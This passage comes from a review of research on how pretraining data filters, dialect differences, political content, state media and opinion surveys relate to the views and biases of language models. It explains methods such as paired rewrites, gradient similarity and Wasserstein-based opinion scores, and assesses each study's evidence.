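A review of a chocolate and rose tea, for example, scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which has a heading and calls the writer "a user", scored 2.76, close to the cut-off. A post inviting readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79 after a rewrite that kept the poem and mainly removed the writer's chatty tone. A lesson on binary code fell from 4.17 to 4.15. A heading doesn't make a tea review more useful in a classroom, so the classifier must be responding partly to form.

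Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz worry mainly that someone could disguise poor or malicious text to get it into a corpus. For representation, it matters more that the filter rejects some pages it would accept if the same facts were written in another style. People who write casually about their own lives probably lose more pages as a result. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not record who wrote the pages, so their study does not show which groups these people belong to. They also did not train a language model, so the effect of the filter's preference on a model's answers is unknown.

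### What else a rewrite changes

A language model, Qwen, wrote all of the Wikipedia-style pages, and that alone could raise their scores. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on a language model's ratings, which may favor prose like a language model's own. Qwen would also probably correct spelling, repair broken sentences and remove leftover menus, whatever the target style.

*Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of why essays by students from different social backgrounds get different marks, used a GPT model to rewrite each essay at six levels of writing quality. As a control, the model also rewrote each essay six more times with no instructions about style, to show how much a score changes merely because an AI rewrote the essay. The study also had a language model check every rewrite and discarded those that altered the content.

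Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz describe neither step, though they acknowledge that automatic rewriting makes some mistakes. The rewritten binary lesson, for example, ends with a new sentence recommending it to educators as practical and engaging. Without neutral rewrites, nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from Wikipedia's style and how much from tidier prose, though both are effects of form if the facts stayed the same.

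They also asked whether the fault lay in the classifier or in the AI ratings it was trained on. Three students rated each of 100 pages using the same criteria as the AI rater, Llama 3.1 70B, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower. This suggests that the AI ratings are too high, but the choice of pages exaggerates the gap. The team picked pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting and spread them evenly across the AI rater's scale. Few web pages get high ratings, so the sample included many pages that the AI had rated unusually high, and almost any second rater would rate those lower.

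Encyclopedic features such as a heading and an impersonal tone might raise a page's score because few bad pages have them, rather than because they resemble an encyclopedia. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifier-based filters improve test results, but not because the text they keep is closer to their good examples. The filters mainly keep text that is far from most of the bad examples. This finding comes from classifiers that contrast good examples with bad ones, so it may not apply to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which predicts a rating.

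### An AI rater's preference for English

An earlier study found a preference for one language over others, but without paired texts. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5 compare two texts at a time on one of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They collected judgments on 250,000 pairs for each quality and trained a small model to turn them into a rating, s, for any text:

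chance of preferring B to A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s of B − s of A)))

Wettig and colleagues had told GPT-3.5 to ignore the language of the texts, but when they rated Wikipedia pages in different languages, English pages tended to get higher ratings. A text rated one point above another should be preferred over it about 73% of the time.

This comparison is weaker than a paired test because the pages were different documents. English Wikipedia has more editors than any other edition, and its articles may be more detailed on average, so some of the English pages' advantage may reflect better quality. The ratings also came from the small model, which may handle other languages less well than GPT-3.5 does. Rating the same articles before and after translation would have removed the differences in content, but not the small model's possible weakness in other languages.

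Among pages in English, the quality ratings differed little by region. Wettig and colleagues used them to sample a tenth of the AboutMe websites. Sampling by educational value kept 8% of pages linked to Eastern Asia and 10% of those linked to Northern Europe. The share kept varied more by topic, from 6% for fashion to 16% for research and universities. The sampling was partly random, and the gaps were much larger when the team kept only the top-rated pages.

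Wettig and colleagues also noticed that some pages rated highly for educational value were about schools or universities but taught nothing. A rewrite that adds a phrase such as "educational resource", as the rewrite of the binary lesson did, could likewise be rated higher just for mentioning education.

### Giving models the same text in two dialects

Researchers can also give paired texts to a finished model instead of to a filter. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) does this with three collections. One contains tweets in African American English that people rewrote in standard American English. Another contains passages that a program converted from standard English into five dialects. The third is ReDial, a set of problems in mathematics, logic, coding and planning. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built it for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning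 Tasks* by hiring 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 standard problems. The speakers checked that each other's versions sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no essential information had changed.

Yang first compared how models split the texts into tokens. A tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and breaks rarer spellings into pieces, so "building" might be one token and "buildin'" three. Across seven tokenizers, the tweets in African American English needed on average seven more tokens per hundred words than their standard versions, so users who pay by the token pay slightly more. In the program's conversions, Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens than standard English, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer.

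Yang then gave eight models a revised version of ReDial. These are the results when the models reasoned step by step:

| Model | Correct in standard English | Correct in African American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
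| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 |

Every model did worse in African American English, by 3.5 points on average. Without step-by-step reasoning, the gaps ranged from 2.1 to 5.2 points. Lin and colleagues had found an average gap of 6.8 points in older models that answered directly, but Yang changed the format and some of the wording, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

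Memorization could explain some of this gap, because the standard problems come from public test sets that may be in the models' training data, whereas the dialect versions are much newer. Yang replaced the function names in the coding problems to reduce this effect. Yang also added typing errors to the standard problems or translated them, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. Translation also removes the familiar wording, so memorization is less likely to explain the whole gap. But many models were trained heavily on translated text, so a better test would add a third version of each problem, reworded in standard English.

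### Removing the tokenizer's effect

Extra tokens might themselves cause the errors. To test this, Yang split every problem into single characters before giving it to nine models, so that "building" and "buildin'" were both split letter by letter. If the usual splitting caused the errors, the accuracy gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. A simple classifier could also still identify a problem's dialect from the models' internal states at least 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

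The way a tokenizer splits a question when someone asks it therefore does not seem to cause most of the gap. But the test cannot rule out an effect during training, because all nine models learned from text split in the usual way, and changing the input afterwards does not change what they learned.

### Comparing what a model would learn

Yang also compared gradients, which show how a text would change a model in training. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training on a text adjusts each one slightly to improve the model's predictions of that text. The gradient gives the direction and size of these adjustments. If two texts have similar gradients, training on either would change the model in much the same way.

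The usual measure of similarity between two gradients, a and b, is the cosine:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity between the parameter changes from two texts is 1 when the changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and training on one text would change them by +2 and +1. A text that would change them by +4 and +2 would have a similarity of 1 with the first, because the changes are in the same proportion. A text that would change them by +2 and −1 would have a similarity of 0.6 with the first.

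Yang measured this for nine base models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, using ReDial.

| Standard problem compared with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A different standard problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with random characters added | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American English | 0.35 |
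| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

The two dialect versions of one problem were thus less alike, as training material, than two different problems in standard English. The models also predicted the dialect versions less well. The average loss was 0.56 higher per token, which means the models typically gave the actual next token about 57% as much probability.

Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text. The loss figures show that dialect text is harder to predict, but the direction of a gradient shows what a model would learn from a text, not how easily. A model that knows a dialect poorly has more to learn about its spelling and grammar, and this alone would make the gradients differ. The "unrelated" texts are also more alike than two random web pages would be, because they are all test problems in similar formats.

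Model size also matters. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which developed this use of gradients, compared web texts with translations and altered copies of themselves. In weaker models, the gradients for a text and some of its versions were no more alike than those for unrelated texts, because they mostly reflected surface features such as language and capital letters. In more capable models, the gradients for versions with the same meaning became clearly more alike. The dialect gap might therefore shrink in models larger than the ones Yang tested.

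For these smaller models, though, the gradients did not match, so standard pages are not a full substitute for dialect pages with the same content. Filtering out the dialect pages can therefore change what a model learns, even if the corpus keeps the standard ones.

### Rules, rewrites and real speech

The results on tokens for Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English all use text from *Multi-VALUE* (2022), a program that applies grammatical rules to standard sentences. Native speakers compared sentences before and after each rule was applied, and majorities accepted at least 81% of the examples for every rule. The number of judges ranged from 29 for Chicano English to one for urban African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which used a similar program to test models that score answers in post-training, reports at least 91.4% for each of ten rules but still lists naturalness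 as a limitation. A passage can follow every rule and still be unlike anything a speaker would write, because people also choose different words and vary how much dialect they use.

When Lin and colleagues inserted some features of African American English into standard problems, models did worse, but the drop was smaller than on versions written by speakers of the dialect. Tests that use text altered by rules may therefore understate the gap in performance between standard and African American English.

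Test questions rewritten by speakers are closer to real use, but few people would spontaneously write a logic puzzle. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) instead starts from 17,479 real tweets and uses a language model to translate them into standard English. It then gives six models the first part of a tweet and asks which of two continuations fits better. The models tended to choose standard English even when the opening was in African American English. This test is less well controlled because an AI wrote the standard English continuations and people wrote the others, so the models may partly have preferred AI prose.

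In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations between people and chatbots before identical questions on subjects such as medical advice and salaries. On some subjects, the two models they tested answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and white users. But the conversations differed in content as well as style, so the models may have reacted to what people had talked about.

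### Whether filters cause the gap

*The Dialect Tax* shows that models treat two dialects unequally, but it does not show that quality filters are the reason. Yang trained no models and says the experiments cannot identify when the gap arises. African American English may already have been scarce in the crawl, or a blocklist may have removed it. The gap could also come from post-training, although Yang found no consistent bias there. Ten reward models, which score answers during post-training, leaned slightly towards standard English on coding problems and towards African American English on logic and planning.

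The Wikipedia-style test shows that filters respond to form, but it did not include dialects. None of these studies put dialect pairs through a quality filter. Doing so would connect the two kinds of evidence, though the existing pairs are not ideal, because FineWeb-Edu's filter would probably reject most tweets in either dialect and ReDial's problems are unlike ordinary web pages. A better test would have speakers rewrite forum posts and how-to pages in their own dialect, and would include a second standard version of each page to measure how much rewriting alone changes the score.

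## Comparing the views in training data with a model's answers

Tests with paired texts can show what a filter responds to, but not which opinions remain in a corpus after every filter has run. Several teams have measured those opinions and compared them with the answers of models trained on similar text. None of the teams set out to study filters, but their results are still relevant. If differently filtered corpora contain much the same opinions, filtering probably has little effect on which opinions remain.

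### Left- and right-leaning documents

The broadest of these comparisons is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), which has since been revised to cover newer models. It covers three open models whose pretraining corpora do not overlap. Pythia was trained on the Pile and Falcon 2 on RefinedWeb. Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 and then, in a shorter stage, on Dolmino 3, a more heavily filtered mix. The team randomly sampled about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3 and between 175,000 and 194,000 from each of the other corpora, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. They also examined two datasets from Olmo 3's post-training.

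Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one of them found a leaning, the document got that label, and if they found opposite leanings, it got Gemma's label. Neutral documents include those without political content and those that take a centrist position. The models' instructions defined left and right in American terms, with "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "corporate welfare" of left-leaning language.

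| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 post-training, sample answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 post-training, preferences between answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

These ratios depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. On American news articles that people had labeled, it identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it probably undercounts the left more. It also labeled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. It must make that mistake less often on ordinary web pages, because it gave only 6% of Dolma 3 a left or right label. But if it mislabeled one neutral page in fifty, about a third of its left and right labels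 would be wrong. Among the news articles, the wrong labels split fairly evenly between left and right, which pushes a ratio towards 1, so the true ratios could be higher than those in the table. A second check, on 145 documents from Dolma, gave better results, but it included no neutral documents and so couldn't detect this kind of mistake.

The team also looked at which news outlets the political pages came from. Of the pages from outlets on their list, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. This is weak support because the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and the team counted only pages the classifier had already labeled left or right.

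Some of the skew may come from popular American news itself. The same list covers the 94 most-visited American news outlets of 2019. In a sample of their articles, people labeled 1,148 as left-leaning and 627 as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.8. If that sample is typical, a corpus could get a ratio close to 2 just by including popular American news, whatever quality filter its developers used.

### Stances on eight policy issues

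A document's general leaning says little about its position on a particular policy. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. Four of these are left-wing: a larger welfare state, stronger environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. The other four are right-wing: free-market economics, restrained public spending, law and order, and tighter limits on migration. They gave each corpus a score on each policy:

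stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The stance score runs from −1 to 1. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. On law and order, 705 documents were in favor and 919 were opposed, which gives a score of −0.13.

To score the models on the same policies, the team used 239 statements, such as one on free childcare, from European websites that help people decide how to vote. They worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 answers per statement.

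The models' stances closely followed those of their corpora, with an average correlation of 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. The correlation was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile. The Pythia correlation was not statistically significant, and the model gave many invalid answers. For the post-trained versions of Olmo 3 and their post-training data, the correlations were between 0.93 and 0.96.

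The Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as the finished assistant on every issue, although its answers were less consistent. Pretraining therefore seems to set the direction of a model's stances. Post-training could strengthen them, since stances were significantly stronger in the sample answers than in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. Some of that difference may come from how assistants talk. Many of the political documents in the post-training data are about stereotypes, respect and inclusion, and the classifier may count an assistant's refusal to write a stereotype as left-leaning.

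### Evidence against a large role for filters

The views in the four pretraining corpora were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, and they leaned the same way on every issue.

RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 were filtered in very different ways. RefinedWeb's developers used rules but no quality classifier. For Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 team used a quality classifier to drop pages and repeat the best-scoring ones, and changed the mix of topics. Even so, the two corpora correlated at 0.956. Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and curation have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics. The two corpora also agreed on all eight issues, and they would probably have disagreed on at least one if quality classifiers often turned support for a policy into opposition.

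Curation was associated with differences in the strength of stances. The team compared the Pile and RefinedWeb with Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 on each issue and found a significant difference in 15 of the 32 comparisons. On free-market economics, one pair of corpora had a stance about twice as strong as the other pair's. A stance of −0.48 means that 26% of the documents with a position support the policy, while −0.24 means 38% do.

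The balance between left and right varied by a similar amount. Left-leaning documents made up 72% of the political documents in the Pile, 69% in RefinedWeb, 64% in Dolma 3 and 73% in the corpus for the earlier Olmo 2, which drew on DCLM. If the same classifier labeled both Olmo corpora, one developer's successive corpora differed as much as those of different developers. The corpora also differ in sources and dates, so the filters may not be the cause.

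### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when the scores differ. Suppose that 75% and 65% of the documents in a corpus support two left-wing policies, while 35% and 25% support two right-wing ones. A filter shifts every issue 10 points to the left, raising support for the left-wing policies to 85% and 75% and lowering support for the right-wing ones to 25% and 15%. The correlation between the scores before and after filtering is 0.997, although the balance of opinion has changed on every issue. A correlation of 0.96 between corpora is therefore good evidence that filters rarely reverse a majority, but weak evidence that they leave its size unchanged.

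The study also did not include an unfiltered crawl, so all of its corpora had been filtered. If most developers remove the same kinds of pages, their corpora will resemble one another but may all differ from the web. This is less of a problem for quality classifiers, because RefinedWeb did not use one, but RefinedWeb shares other filtering steps with the rest, such as language identification.

The correlations between models and corpora are weaker evidence than they look, partly because they cover only eight issues. Falcon 2's correlation with RefinedWeb, which it was trained on, is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Every corpus also leaned towards the four left-wing policies and against the four right-wing ones. A hypothetical model that supported all four left-wing policies equally, and opposed all four right-wing ones just as strongly, would have a higher correlation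 with RefinedWeb, at 0.91. Most of the correlation may therefore reflect a general lean to the left, which a model could get from many sources, including post-training.

Because the corpora resemble one another, a model must also correlate with corpora it never saw. If a model's correlation with its own corpus is a, and that corpus's correlation with another one is b, the model's correlation with the other corpus has to lie within these limits:

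ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Falcon 2's answers correlate with its own training data at 0.88 (a), and that data correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.956 (b). The correlation between Falcon 2's answers and Dolma 3 must then be between 0.70 and 0.98, so Falcon 2 could match Dolma 3 better than its own training data. If the link between training data and answers is causal, models should match their own corpora best. The published results do not show whether they do, because they include only each model's correlation with its own data.

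Five of the seven pairs also come from Olmo 3 at different stages, so the average of 0.88 comes from three model families rather than seven independent tests. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and do not claim that changing the data would change a model's answers in proportion.

### Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, covered more issues and compared models with people as well as with corpora. They used a survey that asked Americans about 32 Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 answers on each. One question was whether states could ban religious gatherings during the pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, and 77% of Republicans agreed with it, compared with 29% of Democrats.

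The team put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each. They then searched five corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection" for a case about executions. They used Llama 3 70B to rate each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5, and took the average as the corpus's view of the case.

Two versions of the first Olmo model correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those for the eight broad issues, but they are less likely to be due to chance because they are based on 32 cases. Both versions and GPT-4o agreed significantly more with three of the corpora than with the public, Democrats, Republicans or the Court. But Llama 3 70B agreed about as well with Democrats (0.48) as with RedPajama (0.53), the public corpus most similar to its training data, and the multilingual model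 BLOOMZ did not correlate significantly with any corpus.

The study also confirms that models correlate with corpora they were not trained on. Six of the eight models, all except BLOOMZ and the older T0, correlated significantly with each of Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. A correlation between a model and a corpus is therefore poor evidence that that corpus shaped the model.

Llama 3 70B judged the documents and was also one of the models tested. If it tends to interpret documents as agreeing with its own views, and other models share those views, the corpora will seem closer to the models than they are. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a person's on a small sample, so such a bias is possible. It would skew the comparison in favor of the corpora, because people's survey answers were not interpreted by a language model.

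The two studies disagree about how closely the Pile matches other corpora. Xu and colleagues found that C4 and the Pile correlated less well with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than those three did with one another, and they suggest that different curation may be the reason. Ceron and colleagues found that the Pile agreed closely with every other corpus they tested. Both results could be right if curation matters more for narrow questions than for broad policies. For example, C4's blocklist removes some serious writing about same-sex marriage, and several of the cases concern gay rights. But the keyword searches were also noisier, with fewer than 100 Dolma documents for some cases, and random error alone would lower the correlations.

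*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for political bias in C4 alone. Ceron and colleagues describe its method as a keyword search on very specific topics. A study of one finished corpus can measure the corpus's political lean, but finding out how much of that lean C4's filters caused requires a comparison with the text they removed.

### How governments shape what is on the web

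Governments, as well as developers, select the text available for training. They fund some news outlets, control others and censor their critics before a crawler visits any page. In survey terms, this changes the sampling frame, and filters cannot restore articles that censors blocked from publication.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media reaches training data. They matched outlets from a database of state-funded media to web addresses, then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, which yielded 118 million articles in 114 languages. The database also includes ratings of each outlet's editorial independence. For example, the BBC is rated as independent and Russia's RT as controlled.

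State media made up 0.36% of pages in the English data in 2013, about 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets rose from 39% of those state media pages to 93%, but because state media's overall share fell, they grew only from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

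Controlled outlets' share of the English data barely rose, while independent outlets almost disappeared from it. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. Blocking crawlers resembles survey non-response more closely than quality filtering does, because the publishers chose not to take part.

The controlled share also depends on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, but the database changed its rating of the American agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled that year. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share would have risen from 33% to 82%.

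State media matters much more in languages with little other text online.

| Language | State media's share of pages | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | not given |
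| Chinese | 0.2% | not given |

Controlled outlets therefore supply about 10% of the Uyghur pages. Those pages may not all express one government's views, because the controlled category now includes both Chinese outlets and Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster with a long record of reporting in Uyghur. In Norwegian and Māori, all the state media comes from independent public broadcasters, so a developer who removed it would probably lose good training text.

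Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreigners. In a sample of articles from government-controlled outlets, Li and colleagues found 215,984 in English from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. On most topics about Crimea, at least 95% of the statements came from Russian outlets, which wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. An English corpus contains much other reporting on Crimea, so these figures don't show the overall balance of a model's training data.

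### From Chinese state media to a model's answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies, five of them on China. Earlier research had identified about 530,000 newspaper articles in China that followed scripts from the central government. The team added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

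One study searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. It treated two documents as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequence counts was at least 0.2. Human readers judged that at least 86% of pairs just above this threshold involved copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the average rate.

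Waight and colleagues' figure of 1.64% is eight times the 0.2% that Li and colleagues found for Chinese. This seems to be mainly because Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared. Only 12% of the matches Waight and colleagues found came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites that had copied or incorporated the wording, often in only part of a page.

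Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so a second study tested whether their models had memorized the same text. The team gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models were therefore probably trained on such text, but this does not show that the text changed the opinions in their answers.

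A training experiment addressed that gap by giving Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, further pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on other CulturaX documents. All versions then had the same English post-training. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version trained without the Chinese documents.

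After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favorable, but less so. When the team asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democracy, while the model trained on CulturaX documents answered that it was an autocratic state. The effect also appeared when questions were in other languages, and was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese.

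This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the team changed only the training data. However, the share of state media was unrealistically high. Every document in the scripted set was state media, whereas fewer than 2 in 100 documents in CulturaX matched it. The model also read the articles at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how closely this resembles commercial training. The experiment also did not test a filter, so it shows that the selection of documents can affect a model's answers, but not that quality filters do.

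Two further studies tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about China, translated into one language to hide which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable 75% of the time, compared with 53%, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When a language model judged the answers about China, the percentage was higher for larger models. It was 84% for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-3.5, and 88% for Claude Opus and 69% for Claude Sonnet. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

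The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models gave answers more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little between languages, or the English answers were slightly more favorable. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

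These differences between languages could have explanations other than state control. People who write in Chinese may think better of the Chinese government than people who write about it in English, even when no official scripts what they write. The training experiment gives this some support, since ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favorable. But censorship affects what ordinary people write, so that text may reflect state control too. Waight and colleagues say that each result on its own could have a more harmless explanation, and they base their argument on all six together.

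In a different kind of test, Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles before asking them about disputed territories, and the answers moved towards the claims of the country the articles came from. This matters for chatbots that search the web, but it provides little evidence about pretraining.

### Whether quality filters add or remove state media

Neither team compared the share of state media before and after quality filtering. FineWeb and CulturaX had both gone through filters before the teams counted anything.

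The audits of English filters suggest that a classifier like GPT-3's would raise state media's share of the data. When Lucy and colleagues set such a classifier to keep a tenth of all pages, it kept 27% of pages about news. If it treated state media like other news, a share of 0.2% would grow to about 0.5%. It probably would not favor independent outlets over controlled ones, because Gururangan and colleagues found that it scored reliable and unreliable news about equally. The effect of FineWeb-Edu's classifier is harder to predict, since it favors history and politics but also selects for text that suits a classroom. Because Li and colleagues have published their set of articles, researchers could measure this effect fairly easily by counting how many of the FineWeb articles from each kind of outlet are also in FineWeb-Edu.

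Some developers already filter state media deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual European model, describes steps to limit Russian state propaganda, including extra filtering of Russian text on particular topics. It argues that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, for instance on LGBT rights, so the official position appears to have more support on the Russian web than it really does.

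Blocking a list of websites would remove only some of the official Russian wording. If that wording spreads as official Chinese wording does, most of it is on sites that no such list would include. Filtering by topic removes more of it, but also removes any surviving independent writing on the topic, and it cannot add the views that people in Russia were afraid to publish.

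## Putting opinion surveys and regional knowledge tests to models

Researchers can also give a model survey questions that thousands of people in known groups and countries have already answered. They can then see which groups and countries gave answers closest to the model's.

### From option probabilities to a distance

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's American polls. They showed a model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They then excluded refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

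Suppose a poll asks how much the government should spend on rural buses, with four options labeled A to D. A model gives the four letters probabilities of 8%, 56%, 12% and 4%. These add up to 80%, so we divide each by 0.8 to make them total 100%. The results form the model's row in this invented table.

| | A lot more | A little more | A little less | A lot less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 70% | 15% | 5% |
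| Country people | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| City people | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

Santurkar and colleagues measured the gap between two rows with the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement that turns one row into the other, where moving every answer by one option counts as 1. To calculate it, add up each row from the left and compare the running totals. The model's totals after the first three options are 10, 80 and 95, and those of country people are 40, 70 and 90. The gaps of 30, 10 and 5 points add up to a distance of 0.45. For city people the distance is 0.55. A last step converts each distance to a score between 0 and 1:

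similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The model scores 0.85 with country people and 0.82 with city people, so it looks slightly closer to country people. The final score is the average over all questions.

A program that ignored the question and chose answers at random would score 0.83 with rural people and 0.90 with urban people. The measure gives higher scores to answers that are spread out, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned anything about the group.

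### American groups and the effect of post-training

Santurkar and colleagues compared the survey answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 American groups. Every group answered more like the general public than any model did. The typical gap between a model and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

Base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes. Answers from OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The table compares davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, with a post-trained successor.

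| Similarity to | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal people | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| People with incomes under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| People with incomes of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Post-training reversed the order of the income groups. It also lowered the score with every group, mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For instance, when asked about approval of President Joe Biden, it almost always gave the most common liberal answer, although real liberals disagree with one another. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to the base models, so post-training does not always have this effect.

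The base models may score higher partly because the metric rewards spread-out answers. OpenAI's small ada model scored higher than the much larger davinci with every income group and every ideological group, which would be odd if the metric mainly measured how well a model had learned American opinion.

All nine models scored low with people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually raised its score, but the differences between groups remained.

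More recent evidence also favors base models. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites an August 2026 study by Grief-Albert and co-authors that used the same Pew panel. That study found that base models' answers were distributed more like people's than their post-trained versions' answers were, and better preserved the differences between demographic groups.

### Countries

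In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one post-trained Anthropic model, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They did not report results for a base model, though they found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on which countries the model resembled.

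Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, sometimes much too far. For example, about 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable and 42% said it was acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model assigned 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". It exaggerated a conservative tendency and almost entirely left out the most common Russian answer.

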